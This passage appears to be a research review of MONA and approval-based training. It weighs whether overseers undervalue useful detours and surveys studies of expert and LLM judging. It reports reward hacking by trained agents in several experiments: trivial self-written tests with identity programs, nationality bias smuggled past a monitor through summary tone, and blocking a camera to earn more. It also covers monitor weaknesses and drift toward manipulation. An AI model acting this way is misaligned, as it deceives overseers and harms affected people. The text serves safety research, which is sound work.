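Building the tool now scores −2, worse than before, but using it earns 5, so the whole detour still beats direct editing by 3, as in the original problem. The extra rewards total −6 on either route because the potential of the halfway point is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. The totals would be the same if the overseer had forecast 0 or 50 for that point.

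An agent trained myopically on these same shaped rewards would compare −2 with 0 and never build the profiler. The overseer makes the same mistake in both cases, but only myopic training makes it permanent. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based rewards makes the same updates throughout learning as an agent without them that starts with different estimates of its actions' values. The forecast therefore acts as a first guess that experience can overwrite, whereas under MONA it remains part of the score.

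A bad potential can therefore only slow the agent's search, though the delay may be long. If an agent would complete a detour only once in 10,000 attempts even without a poor forecast discouraging it, training may well end before the discouraged agent finds the detour. Good forecasts don't always speed up learning either. In simulated robot tasks, Cheng and colleagues found that a standard algorithm performed worse with potential-based rewards added than with the original reward alone. They suggest that the algorithm was sensitive to the changed scale of the rewards, and that it still had to explore far ahead to work out which steps mattered.

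The subtraction in the formula is essential. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that, apart from rescaling, any other added reward may lead to a worse policy unless the designer can assume more about the task. In an earlier case, researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle toward a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect the reward forever. With a potential, the agent would have lost as much reward riding away from the goal as it gained riding toward it.

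Van Roy (2025) shows in *Reward Learning* that the same thing can happen when a designer adds an overseer's sense of value to the reward and then trains over a long horizon. In his example, an agent must pass through an intermediate state, where its reward is −1, to reach a goal with a large reward. After each success, it must wait a long time before trying again. Suppose the goal's reward is 20, the wait lasts about 100 steps, and the designer gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 because it leads to the goal. Under the designer's reward, an agent that keeps reaching the goal averages about 0.2 per step, while one that stays at the intermediate state gets 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there, and its true reward is −1 at every step. Van Roy connects this to an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which an agent trained on people's preferences climbed a ladder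 on the way to a key and stalled at the top.

MONA avoids this trap because the agent never adds up approval over time. At the intermediate state it compares the forecast for staying with the forecast for moving on, and an accurate overseer gives moving on the higher score. Far-sighted scores are safe if training is myopic or if the scores take the form of a potential, but not if they serve as ordinary rewards over a long horizon.

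Potential-based shaping discourages detours less than MONA does, but it also preserves the incentive to hack the reward. If rigging the timer earns the highest measured reward, it remains the best policy whichever potential is used.

### Fading out the forecast

Cheng and colleagues developed a method between these two. They call the forecast a heuristic, h, and introduce a setting λ between 0 and 1 that controls how much the agent relies on it. The agent receives the reward

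r(s, a) + (1 − λ)γ × E[h(s′)]

and uses λγ as its discount factor in place of γ. If λ is 0, the agent is fully myopic and depends on the forecast for all its foresight, an arrangement that Farquhar and colleagues describe as formally similar to their own. If λ is 1, the forecast drops out and ordinary reinforcement learning remains.

The agent's loss provably splits into bias, which comes from solving a problem that the forecast has distorted, and regret, which comes from solving that problem imperfectly. Lowering λ shortens the horizon and makes the problem easier to solve with limited data, so the regret tends to fall, but a bad forecast then does more damage. The proposed solution is to start with a low λ and raise it toward 1 during training, so that the agent relies on the forecast early in its search and increasingly on experience later.

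Cheng and colleagues show what makes a forecast useful with a small example, in which an agent moves along a row of ten cells. It can turn left for a quick reward or go right, where it first has to accept a penalty but does better in the end. They tested the value functions of two policies as forecasts, one short-sighted and one that moved at random. The random policy earned less from the starting cell, but its forecast was better because its values rose and fell along the row in the same pattern as the optimal ones. The agent found the best policy with that forecast even when λ was 0.5 or less, but with the short-sighted policy's forecast it failed at 0.5 and succeeded only as λ approached 1. An overseer who performs a task better therefore doesn't always judge it better, because a good performer with a short-sighted view can rank the intermediate situations wrongly.

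Cheng and colleagues also tested the method on five simulated robot tasks, with 30 runs for each configuration. It generally learned faster than the same algorithm without a forecast, though the gain was minor in one task and it may have settled on a worse solution in another. For a developer worried about reward hacking, the drawback is that once λ reaches 1 at the end of the schedule, the agent is optimizing measured outcomes again and has the same incentive to exploit flaws in the measure.

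### Looking more than one step ahead

Farquhar and colleagues suggest lengthening the horizon to a fixed number of steps, M. The agent then counts its next M rewards in full and relies on the overseer's forecast for everything after them. MONA is the case M = 1, and a horizon that covers the whole task is ordinary reinforcement learning.

With M = 2, the agent in the profiler example counts both the penalty for building the tool and the reward of 10 for using it, so the detour scores 9 whatever the overseer thinks of profilers. A longer horizon can help even if it ends before the reward arrives. In the four-step version, an agent with M = 3 needs the overseer's judgment only after three steps, when the tool may be printing its first measurements and its usefulness may be easier to see.

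An agent with a two-step horizon will just as readily find a two-step reward hack, such as rigging the timer and then submitting slow code. In a small grid world, Farquhar and colleagues found that longer horizons tended to improve performance but also made hacking more common. Rewards beyond the horizon can also influence earlier choices indirectly. When the agent with M = 2 evaluates its first action, the result depends on its next action, which training has shaped using a reward one step further on. Farquhar and colleagues say these indirect effects are hard to predict but probably less harmful than optimizing for the later rewards directly.

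Nor does a longer horizon always improve performance. Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample in which an agent makes a single choice between two paths and then collects three rewards:

| Path | First reward | Second reward | Third reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
| Lower | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent with M = 1 compares 1 with −1 and takes the upper path, which is the right choice. An agent with M = 2 compares −9 with 9 and takes the lower path, for a total of −91. An agent with M = 3 sees all three rewards and takes the upper path. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the agent with M = 1 was lucky. Optimizing perfectly over the full length of the task always does at least as well as optimizing over a shorter horizon.

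In the example, the agent chooses wrongly with a horizon of two because there is no overseer to forecast the third reward. An accurate forecast would have added 100 to the upper path's value and subtracted 100 from the lower path's, and the agent would have chosen correctly. A developer who lengthens the horizon to avoid penalizing detours still needs good forecasts of the rewards beyond it, unless the horizon reaches the end of the task.

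## Do overseers fail to recognize useful detours?

The fullest argument that overseers fail to recognize useful detours comes from the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, in *Thoughts on Process-Based Supervision* (2023). He examines a version of approval-based oversight that he learned about from Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk. In this version, an AI system thinks in private, with no time limit, and then writes down its proposed next step. Occasionally, the overseer picks a proposal at random, studies it carefully without carrying it out, and scores it for training.

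Byrnes imagines one company that insists on training its system on approval and another that lets its team build the most powerful system it can. He doubts that the first company's system could get anything significant done, even if the training works exactly as intended.

He limits this claim to future systems that are far more capable. He thought approval-based oversight might not reduce the capability of 2023 systems, and might even improve it, since those systems were not very good at figuring things out or learning from their mistakes. His view also depends on particular assumptions about how advanced AI will work, and he worries that his objections have good answers he didn't try hard enough to find. Several of them do have partial answers.

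### What the overseer would have to know

An overseer who looks at a single step of a weeks-long project has almost none of the knowledge the agent has built up while working on it. Byrnes gives the example of an AI system that is designing an airplane and proposes to email the bolt supplier to ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel (a heat treatment that makes hardened steel less brittle). This might be exactly the right question or a waste of time, and the overseer would need to know a lot about metallurgy, aerospace engineering and this particular design to tell which.

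The agent is rewarded in training for approval, not for the project's success, so any other proposal that looks as good as the email would earn the same reward. An email about the bolts' coating or the supplier's test equipment might look equally sensible and contribute nothing. Byrnes therefore requires the overseer to do more than see that the email is reasonable. The audit must be able, in principle, to pick the one proposal that advances the project out of 1,000 or 1,000,000 that look like it.

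Picking out a rare useful proposal requires rejecting nearly all the useless ones. Suppose that only one of 1,000 similar emails would help, and that the overseer approves 95 percent of useful proposals and 5 percent of useless ones. The overseer would then approve about 50 useless emails, and an approved email would have about a 2 percent chance of being the useful one. For that chance to reach 50 percent, the overseer could approve no more than about 0.1 percent of the useless emails.

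The standard is easier to meet if the agent already tends to make useful proposals. A language model has learned from a lot of engineers' writing, so its emails are more likely to be useful than a random sample of sensible-looking text. If one in three were useful, about 90 percent of those the same overseer approved would be useful. That advantage may not last, because training reinforces whatever scores highest, including any useless proposals that the overseer consistently overrates.

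Byrnes expects the project to go much worse than if the overseer had done it alone, unless each audit repeats a large part of the work so far. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert whose forecasts it acts on, but they assume that approval correctly reflects how well the expert would do from each situation. An expert who doesn't know what the situation is can't give such approval.

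One reply is that judging a plan is usually easier than coming up with it. A programmer who would not have thought to build a profiler may still see why it would help as soon as someone suggests it. The agent can also explain its plan. For example, it could attach a calculation showing that certain bolts will carry loads close to their limit, which the overseer could check without repeating weeks of design work.

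Byrnes accepts that making every step clear to a boss would be annoying but probably doable, but he objects that an agent trained to maximize approval isn't aiming for clarity. He expects its explanations to start out helpful, become more elaborate, and turn into manipulation or outright falsehood wherever the overseer can't check them. Explanations therefore help most when they are much easier to verify than to discover. The calculation about the bolts probably meets that test, but a hunch formed over hundreds of failed designs probably doesn't.

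### Approving a step for what it might reveal

Many detours are attempts to find something out, and Byrnes thinks approval is especially bad at encouraging these. He imagines an agent developing lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The agent says it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses and proposes to buy the official safety standard for $225.

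The overseer can't tell whether the agent is really unsure. The agent may already know the answer and propose the purchase because doing so looks careful, or it may be confused about something the overseer finds obvious. Unless people can inspect what the agent knows, they can only reward steps that look as though they would resolve its uncertainty. Byrnes considers this very different from rewarding steps that do resolve it.

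A good overseer can approve an action for the information it is likely to bring. Suppose an agent designing a sensor wants to buy a $225 standard to check a legal limit, and a sensor that broke the limit would cost $50,000 to redesign. The standard is worth buying if it lowers the chance of that mistake by more than 0.45 percentage points. Even without knowing what the agent knows, the overseer can see that competent engineers sometimes get such limits wrong. If the agent already knew the limit, approving the purchase wastes $225.

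Building a profiler is a similar case, since it takes fairly little work and programmers know that their guesses about slow code are often wrong. Byrnes's objection is stronger when the information takes a lot of time or money to get and only the agent has reason to want it. If an agent asks for a month of laboratory time to settle a doubt that no human expert shares, the overseer needs to know how serious the doubt is and has little evidence except what the agent says.

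### Good moves that look wrong

Byrnes's last objection is that approval rules out good actions taken for reasons that people don't understand. Like Farquhar and colleagues, he uses AlphaGo's Move 37 as the example. He quotes expert Go players who said that if they had played like AlphaGo, "our teachers would slap our wrists."

Those teachers are realistic examples of good overseers. They know the game well, want the student to win, and teach rules that nearly always hold. A program trained to get their approval for every move would have learned not to play Move 37. AlphaGo could play it because it was also trained on which side won.

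The usual reply is to strengthen the overseer. A Go teacher with a powerful analysis program might well have approved the move after studying it. An agent can then surprise people, as long as the overseer could recognize its idea as good with enough work. Byrnes agrees that long, AI-assisted audits would reduce the problem but doubts that they would remove it.

Move 37 is also weak evidence of how often the problem occurs. People remember it because it worked, and a teacher who punishes strange moves also prevents many that would have lost the game. Byrnes accepts that people may want to rule out actions they can't understand. He claims only that doing so makes the system less capable, which the example shows.

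### Judging an email before the reply comes

In a 2020 post arguing against myopic training, the AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a different difficulty, and in the discussion below the post he also used an email as his example. Under myopic training, the overseer has to decide now whether sending the email was a good idea, whereas under outcome-based training the overseer can give it a reward of zero and wait. If the reply shows that the email was worth sending, a later reward will reinforce it. In the airplane example, outcome-based training doesn't require anyone to know beforehand whether the question about tempering matters. If the supplier's answer reveals that the bolts are too brittle, the reward for catching the fault also reinforces sending the email that uncovered it.

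A commenter who defended myopic training conceded that if people could specify rewards correctly, making them forecast the consequences of each action instead would be a significant handicap. But the commenter argued that they can't. A small error in a reward can let a catastrophic plan earn a high reward, while a small error in approval is unlikely to get such a plan approved, because the overseer can disapprove of the steps leading to the catastrophe. Someone also has to forecast an action's effects, since nobody can wait a hundred years to score it, and the commenter doesn't trust the agent to do that.

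The commenter also suggested a compromise in which the overseer watches the whole attempt before scoring each action. Ngo called this "semi-myopia" and agreed that it would reduce the drawbacks of approval, but said it would bring back the danger that myopic training is meant to remove. If a series of actions tricked the overseer into thinking the final result was excellent, the overseer would give all of those actions high scores, and training would reinforce the whole trick. Letting the overseer see the reply to an email makes a useful detour easier to recognize, but it also lets the agent be rewarded for arranging a misleading reply.

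By the end, Ngo and the commenter had narrowed their disagreement to whether an overseer can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Ngo doubted that an overseer could do this for agents that invent new strategies. The commenter thought that people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb, and expected overseers to be more intelligent than the agents they train, but agreed that an overseer less intelligent than its agent would probably have to look at consequences.

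### How experts score unfamiliar research

A direct test of these arguments would have overseers score an agent's detours and then check which ones proved useful. The closest large-scale evidence comes from people and language models evaluating research ideas, since they also judge work before seeing its results. However, a novel idea is not always a detour, and many detours, such as profiling, are not novel.

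In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) studied a grant competition for research on hormone-related diseases at a US medical school. They recruited 142 accomplished researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of the 150 proposals, for a total of 2,130 evaluations. Evaluators scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was evaluating it.

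To measure novelty, a librarian labeled each proposal with standard medical keywords, about 12 on average. Boudreau and colleagues then calculated what fraction of the keyword pairs in each proposal had never appeared together in PubMed, a database of biomedical publications. A proposal with 12 keywords has 66 pairs, so if 33 were new, its raw novelty would be one half. They ranked the proposals on this measure and compared the ranks with the scores.

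Among the 689 pairs with enough background data, the most novel proposal would score an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, after adjusting for the proposers' records, the subject and other features. That is about one standard deviation of all the scores (2.6 points). At low levels of novelty, slightly more novelty raised the score, and the most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of the overall penalty.

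Evaluators also gave lower scores to work closer to their own field, with a difference of roughly one point between the closest and most distant work. Boudreau and colleagues suggest that this is because specialists notice more flaws. An overseer that was equally harsh on all ideas would do no damage, but penalizing the most unusual ones is the kind of persistent bias that lets losses build up toward Singh and Yee's bound.

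However, the scores may have been right. Boudreau and colleagues had no measure of the proposals' true quality, and they say they cannot rule out that highly novel proposals have worse expected results. If they do, an overseer who marks them down is forecasting accurately. The finding is good evidence that experts are wary of very unfamiliar work, but much weaker evidence that their wariness is mistaken.

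A larger survey suggests where the wariness comes from. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists to rate hypotheses that language models had proposed about puzzles from the scientists' own recent papers. In the 25,139 usable sets of ratings, scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended most on how likely they thought it was to be true. This counted more than twice as much as novelty, which still had a small positive effect. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. So they favored familiar ideas largely because they expected them to work, but nobody tested whether they did.

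Experts have done poorly when researchers have checked their forecasts against results. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed specialists in language processing two research ideas with the same goal and asked which would perform better on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists judged each of 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes per judgment. Their majority vote was right on 48.9 percent of the pairs, no better than a coin toss. Picking the best specialist on each topic after the fact raised this to only 60 percent. These figures are rough because there were only 45 pairs, but they are evidence against the idea that a competent overseer can usually tell which approach will work. The specialists also erred by approving too much, tending to favor mathematically complex ideas that turned out to be less effective.

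*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) found similar overoptimism. The study recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas that experts had already scored. An AI system had generated 24 of the ideas, and people had written the other 19. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on one idea, and new reviewers then scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

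| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Reviewers initially scored the AI system's ideas clearly higher than the human ideas, but this advantage disappeared once the experiments were done. The human ideas then scored higher, though their lead was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. For most measures, an idea's score before the experiments was only weakly related to its score afterward. Experts who judge agents' proposals may therefore approve too many impressive-sounding detours as well as reject useful ones.

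### How language models score unfamiliar research

Few developers could afford to have experts read every step of every attempt, so language models would have to do much of the approving. Bao and colleagues gave several models the same rating instructions as the scientists and found that the models put nearly every hypothesis in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists rated weak ones harshly. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any dimension, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Encouraging the models to use extreme scores made little difference.

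*Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) also found that models avoid extreme scores, and in particular avoid calling an idea "not novel". The paper attributes this to a habit of looking for something new in every idea, whether or not it is there.

Language models also rate machine-written work generously. In Bao and colleagues' comparison, one model gave the scientists' hypotheses an average novelty score of 4.36 and the machine-written ones 6.67. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) compared research questions reconstructed from published papers with questions that models wrote from the same background. Model judges rated the machine-written questions as highly novel and often preferred them to the questions from the papers. Human experts preferred the questions from the papers, partly because many of the machine-written ones were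 narrow or stayed too close to a single source.

An overseer like this would approve so many steps that its scores would hardly separate the useful ones from the rest. Byrnes's standard is designed to expose this failure. The overseer wouldn't reject detours for being strange, but an agent trained on its scores could learn to make its steps sound original.

The scores are unstable too. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid et al., 2026) tested six models on pairs of ideas. One idea in each pair came from a highly rated conference paper that reviewers had praised for originality. The other came from a paper whose originality they had disputed, or from a simple AI generator. In some cases, telling a model that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, without saying which, changed its verdict on more than half the pairs. Accuracy moved by more than 50 percentage points,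 and the same change in wording raised one model's accuracy and lowered another's.

Two opposite verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, so this result doesn't depend on trusting the reviewers. Giving the judges related papers to read or more time to reason helped little. A developer who used one wording throughout would get more consistent scores, but the biases of that wording would affect every step of training. All six models had training data that ended before the conference's 2025 deadline, and later models may be more consistent.

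*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared a model's ratings of research ideas with what researchers later published. An AI system generated 100 ideas using only papers from before June 2023. Jiang scored each idea by whether it closely matched a paper from the following 30 months, and by that paper's citation count and venue. Ideas that a judge model rated as more novel tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.29. The judge gave below-average ratings to 23 ideas that scored well, which tended to be specific technical proposals that looked like small improvements. It often gave high ratings to vague plans for a "unified approach" that matched no paper.

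Jiang acknowledges that the measure is biased. It rewards ideas that many other people also had and gives a score of zero to an original idea that nobody pursued, so it can't show that the judge was wrong about truly unusual work. It does suggest that a model may undervalue a useful step because the step looks dull. The profiler is a fairly good example, since it looks dull but prepares for later work.

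Some of these weaknesses seem to come from how developers use the models. Wen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 did about as well as chance at predicting which of two research ideas was better, even when it could search for related papers. After training on 6,000 past comparisons with known results, it was right on 77 percent of 1,585 new pairs and on 64.4 percent of the 45 pairs that the specialists had judged. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to much smaller models, with 11,488 pairs of ideas.

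*Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) reports that a model's internal activity during reasoning is a better indicator of novelty than its final answer, which tends toward the middle. Using that signal improved performance by 22.3 percent over strong alternatives.

Bao and colleagues trained a small model on scientists' preferences. Its predictions matched those preferences more often than the leading judge models' did, and more often than human reviewers usually agree with one another. But an overseer of exploratory work that is trained on experts' preferences will probably also learn their taste for the familiar, whereas one trained on the results of past experiments can learn where that taste was mistaken.

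### A judge with everything except the results

In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) tested evaluators on an agent's actual work. The agent edited a website to get more people to sign up. After each edit, an evaluator decided whether to keep or undo it. A program used features such as page size and the number of steps in the form to calculate how many simulated visitors would sign up. The agent had no access to this program.

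Park and Choi compared three evaluators. The first relied on the agent's own report. The second, a stronger language model, read the complete files, the changes and its own earlier decisions, and was told to demand evidence and reject by default. The third kept a change only if simulated signups rose. Each evaluator oversaw three runs of six edits. The site averaged 33.3 signups at the start.

| Evaluator | Share of accepted edits that didn't help | Share of real improvements rejected | Final signups |
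|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own report | 56% | 0% | 76.7 |
| Stronger model reading the files | 44% | 37.5% | 86.7 |
| Measured signups | 0% | 0% | 113.0 |

The agent described all 54 of its edits as improvements, so relying on its report meant accepting everything. The stronger model was more selective, but it approved a more attractive opening section that made the page heavier and lost 23 signups. It also rejected two rewrites that would have gained 15 and 16 signups, because it suspected they had broken some links.

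The third evaluator couldn't make either error, because it used the same numbers that defined an improvement. A second task offers a more informative comparison. Its goal was a written list of five features that the site had to have, and the stronger model made no mistakes in judging it. That model judged well when the files contained the answer but failed when success depended on how visitors would respond.

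This supports Ngo's point about the email more than Byrnes's point about missing context. Neither the judge nor the agent knew which edits would work, so no explanation from the agent could have told the judge. When people and models don't know enough to predict a step's result, someone has to try it to find out.

The stronger model judged only eight real improvements, so its 37.5 percent rejection rate represents three edits. One of them removed the email confirmation step for new users. Signups rose by 7, but the judge's stated reason for rejecting the edit was that it would only add unverified accounts, which would be a sound objection for many real businesses. Park and Choi acknowledge that an evaluator tied to a narrow measure lets such changes through.

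The experiment also did not include detours whose benefits came later. Each edit counted as good or bad based on its immediate effect on signups. If an agent had temporarily removed a popular page to rebuild the site, that edit would have counted as bad, even if the rebuilt site later attracted twice as many users.

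## What happened when agents were trained on approval?

Farquhar and colleagues trained agents on approval in three small environments designed to provoke multi-step reward hacking. In two of them, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash did tasks with only two steps. The third was a grid world that allowed longer sequences of actions. In Park and Choi's website experiment, by contrast, evaluators decided which edits to keep, but their decisions didn't train the agent.

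In the language-model tasks, the same overseer gave exactly the same scores under ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA, so any difference in the results came from whether the later step's score also reinforced the earlier step.

### Writing tests, then code

The agent received a short programming problem in plain English, such as deciding whether a triangle has two equal sides. It wrote ten tests, each pairing an input with an expected output, and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests for validity and correctness but ignored how much of the problem they covered. The program's score was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Farquhar and colleagues also ran each program on high-quality tests not used in training and treated those results as the true measure of success.

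In a follow-up post, *MONA three month later*, the MONA team explains that the task stands in for work like complex software development or research, where developers might rely on the agent itself to define success.

The test score had a tenth of the weight of the program score. Suppose a broad set of tests and an easy set are both fully correct, and the agent's program would pass 60 percent of the broad set and all of the easy set. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the broad set leads to a total of 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7 and the easy set to 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so training favors easy tests. Under MONA, both sets earn 0.1, so training favors neither.

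After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was consistently hacking its reward. When told to write a program that sorts a list, it wrote ten identical tests that used an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents scored higher than the MONA agents on the measured reward but lower on the held-out tests.

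So ignoring later rewards made these agents more capable, but only because the ordinary agents could corrupt the measure that trained them. A developer who had the held-out tests could have trained on them directly, but the experiment didn't include that comparison. MONA doesn't always have an advantage even when the measure can be corrupted. *MONA three month later* reports that in early versions of the task, the model rarely tried to hack the reward, and both methods produced safe behavior.

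The MONA agents' progress also involved little discovery, since much of what they gained was probably skill that the model already had. Gemini was good at such problems before this training, so Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a "bad programmer" and write incorrect solutions, which left room for improvement.

One detail bears on detours, which is that the MONA agent wrote broad tests even though the overseer failed to credit this useful step. For a problem about capitalizing words, its tests included whole sentences and single letters, while the ordinary agent tested only single words and an empty input. The untrained model's tests had been correct but somewhat narrow, and MONA gave the agent no incentive to make them easier. An overseer who merely overlooks a useful step may therefore do little harm if the model already tends to take it. If the overseer had deducted points for unusual-looking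 tests, MONA would have trained the agent to stop writing them.

### Loan decisions

In the second language-model task, the agent read an invented loan application, summarized the relevant facts, and then accepted or rejected the application based on the summary alone. A monitor, also a fixed copy of Gemini, deducted points if the summary mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues biased the data so that nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70 percent of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong decision earned −1. An agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and one that used it could average 1.

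The MONA agents scored about 0.4. The ordinary agents scored well above that, and the monitor almost never penalized their summaries. To test whether the agents were using nationality, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agents' performance dropped sharply, but the MONA agents' did not. The ordinary agents had learned to describe the same finances more favorably or more doubtfully depending on nationality, and to base their decisions on that tone.

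The monitor had little to do with this. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the results were almost the same. *MONA three month later* suggests that safety training had already made the model reluctant to mention nationality, so it rarely tried to do so openly. The overseer's scores for the summary therefore had almost no effect on what the agents learned. This makes the experiment mostly a test of myopic training, and it provides little evidence about the effects of good or bad approval.

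MONA gave up as much as 0.6 in training reward per application. Farquhar and colleagues wanted this loss because they considered decisions based on nationality unfair, but the method doesn't depend on that judgment. A slanted summary earned no reward by itself and led to reward only at the next step, as many useful detours do. MONA would also have given the agent no incentive to learn to include a legitimate sign of a reliable borrower if the overseer didn't know to look for it.

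### Approval from a trial run

Farquhar and colleagues also tried basing approval on a trial run. They gave each summary to a frozen copy of the model, which training does not change, and let it make the loan decision. They then used the reward for that decision as the approval for the summary. This looks like a safe way to improve an overseer's foresight, because the agent can't coordinate with its later self if a different model finishes the task.

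The agents quickly learned to hack the reward again. The frozen model responded to the tone of a summary, so the agents learned to use a tone that led it to the rewarded decision. Farquhar and colleagues changed the applicants' nationality and found that the decisions again depended on it.

This generally happens because a trial run rewards anything that improves the measured result, whether or not an overseer would see merit in it. Ordinary training on the loan task began similarly, with the agent's summaries exploiting reactions that the frozen model shared. Later, the agent found a better strategy that depended more on making the decision itself, which made the hack truly multi-step.

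If an overseer can't tell whether a detour will help, an obvious remedy is a trial run. Suppose the agent has built a profiler. A frozen model could try using it to speed up the program, and the agent would earn credit if the tool worked, even if nobody had expected it to. But a frozen model could also finish a hack that the agent had set up. Ngo warned of this kind of problem in 2020, when he discussed letting overseers watch a whole attempt before scoring its steps.

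### Two boxes and a camera

The grid world, Camera Dropbox, let the researchers vary the overseer's foresight. An agent on a four-by-four grid pushes boxes toward a hole in the corner. Each box that falls in adds 1 to the agent's reward, and each move subtracts 0.01. The episode ends after 50 moves, or as soon as a camera sees a box enter the hole. The intended behavior is to push in one box, but the agent can get more reward by first blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes into the hole.

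Farquhar and colleagues gave the agent perfect approval, taken from the value function of a policy that did the task as intended. With a horizon of one move, the agent pushed in one box. As they lengthened the horizon, the agent became more likely to block the camera. In a variant where blocking the camera took more boxes, hacking appeared only at longer horizons.

They then made the overseer less accurate by adding random noise to its forecasts. The noisier the forecasts, the longer the horizon the agent needed to do the task well. A move in the wrong direction usually adds only a couple of extra moves, which lowers the agent's total reward by about 0.02, so an accurate overseer's forecasts for good and bad moves often differ by no more than that. One of the noise levels had a standard deviation of 0.9, large enough to hide such differences. With a longer horizon, the agent can look ahead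 to the reward of 1 for pushing in a box, so it depends less on the forecasts.

Even with a lot of noise, Farquhar and colleagues could find a horizon that gave strong performance without hacking, because they knew what the hack was. They point out that a developer usually wouldn't know how complex the possible hacks were, so would have to choose the horizon conservatively.

They also tried removing approval. The agent then needed a longer horizon to solve the task. It avoided the hack better than an agent with very noisy approval did, so poor forecasts can evidently be worse for safety than no forecasts.

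The noise in these forecasts was random, so we can infer little from it about the effect of a persistent bias against unfamiliar work. The grant evaluators in Boudreau and colleagues' study may have had such a bias.

In another run, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA trained it to stop. This matters for safety because it shows that the method can remove a hack an agent has already learned, as well as keep it from finding one. But the same kind of training can also remove a useful detour that a model already knows. A model that already builds profilers would learn to stop if its overseer consistently preferred small edits.

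### Replacing the perfect overseer

No real overseer has access to the value function of an ideal policy. In March 2026, Heath, an independent researcher, replaced that function in Camera Dropbox with overseers that learned from examples. Two simple classifiers estimated the probabilities that a move belonged to intended behavior and to a hack. The approval was the difference between these probabilities.

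Heath compared the best of these learned overseers with results that the MONA team had released:

| | Ordinary training | MONA with perfect approval | MONA with the best learned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 91.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Intended behavior | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Moves in training | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

Short training, rather than the imperfect overseer, may explain much of the low rate of intended behavior (see the last row of the table). If every episode ran to the 50-move limit, 1,536 moves would give the agent only about 31 attempts at the task, compared with at least 20,000 for the others. Its average true return was −0.363, not far above the −0.5 that an agent would get by wandering until time ran out. Heath interprets the result as a failure to train the agent for long enough.

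The learned overseer may also have caused the failures. Heath trained this overseer on only 512 examples and acknowledges that its signal may have been too weak to teach any coherent behavior. Training an agent with perfect approval for the same 1,536 moves would help separate the two explanations. If that agent also failed most of the time, the length of training would be the more likely cause, and if it succeeded, the learned overseer would be. Heath's main comparison can't settle this because it uses the much longer runs.

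For the same reason, the absence of hacking is weak evidence. As Heath notes, an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. Most settings also had only one run, so chance may have affected the figures.

### The cost MONA's designers expect

Farquhar and colleagues write that agents trained with MONA will avoid harmful strategies that people can't understand, but "they will also not learn incomprehensible strategies that happen to be very good." The researchers expect MONA to earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning "almost by definition".

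They wrote that "we do not recommend that today's systems be trained with MONA" because the harm that the systems of 2025 could do was still limited. They suggested that developers improve their monitoring first.

They made an exception for cases where a developer considers even rare, disguised failures of a safety property unacceptable and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. Training against a weak monitor, they argue, is like treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because the failures that survive are the ones the monitor can't detect. In such cases, MONA may be worth its drawbacks even for a fairly limited system.

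Developers already use a close relative of MONA. *MONA three month later* compares it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a chatbot's individual responses and training makes highly rated responses more likely. That method is also myopic, and it has produced very capable chatbots. But a chatbot's answer is often the finished product, so the person rating it doesn't have to forecast what it will lead to. An agent's decision to spend an hour building a tool is much harder to rate.

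### A detour that the overseer undervalues

None of the three environments contained a legitimate and valuable detour that the overseer penalized. The programming problems had familiar solutions. In the loan task, agents could earn the extra reward only by using nationality. In Camera Dropbox, perfect approval gave credit for every useful move, and agents with worse approval failed because the signal was too weak to guide them to a known solution. The experiments therefore measured the effects of weak approval and could not have shown whether penalizing detours makes agents miss discoveries.

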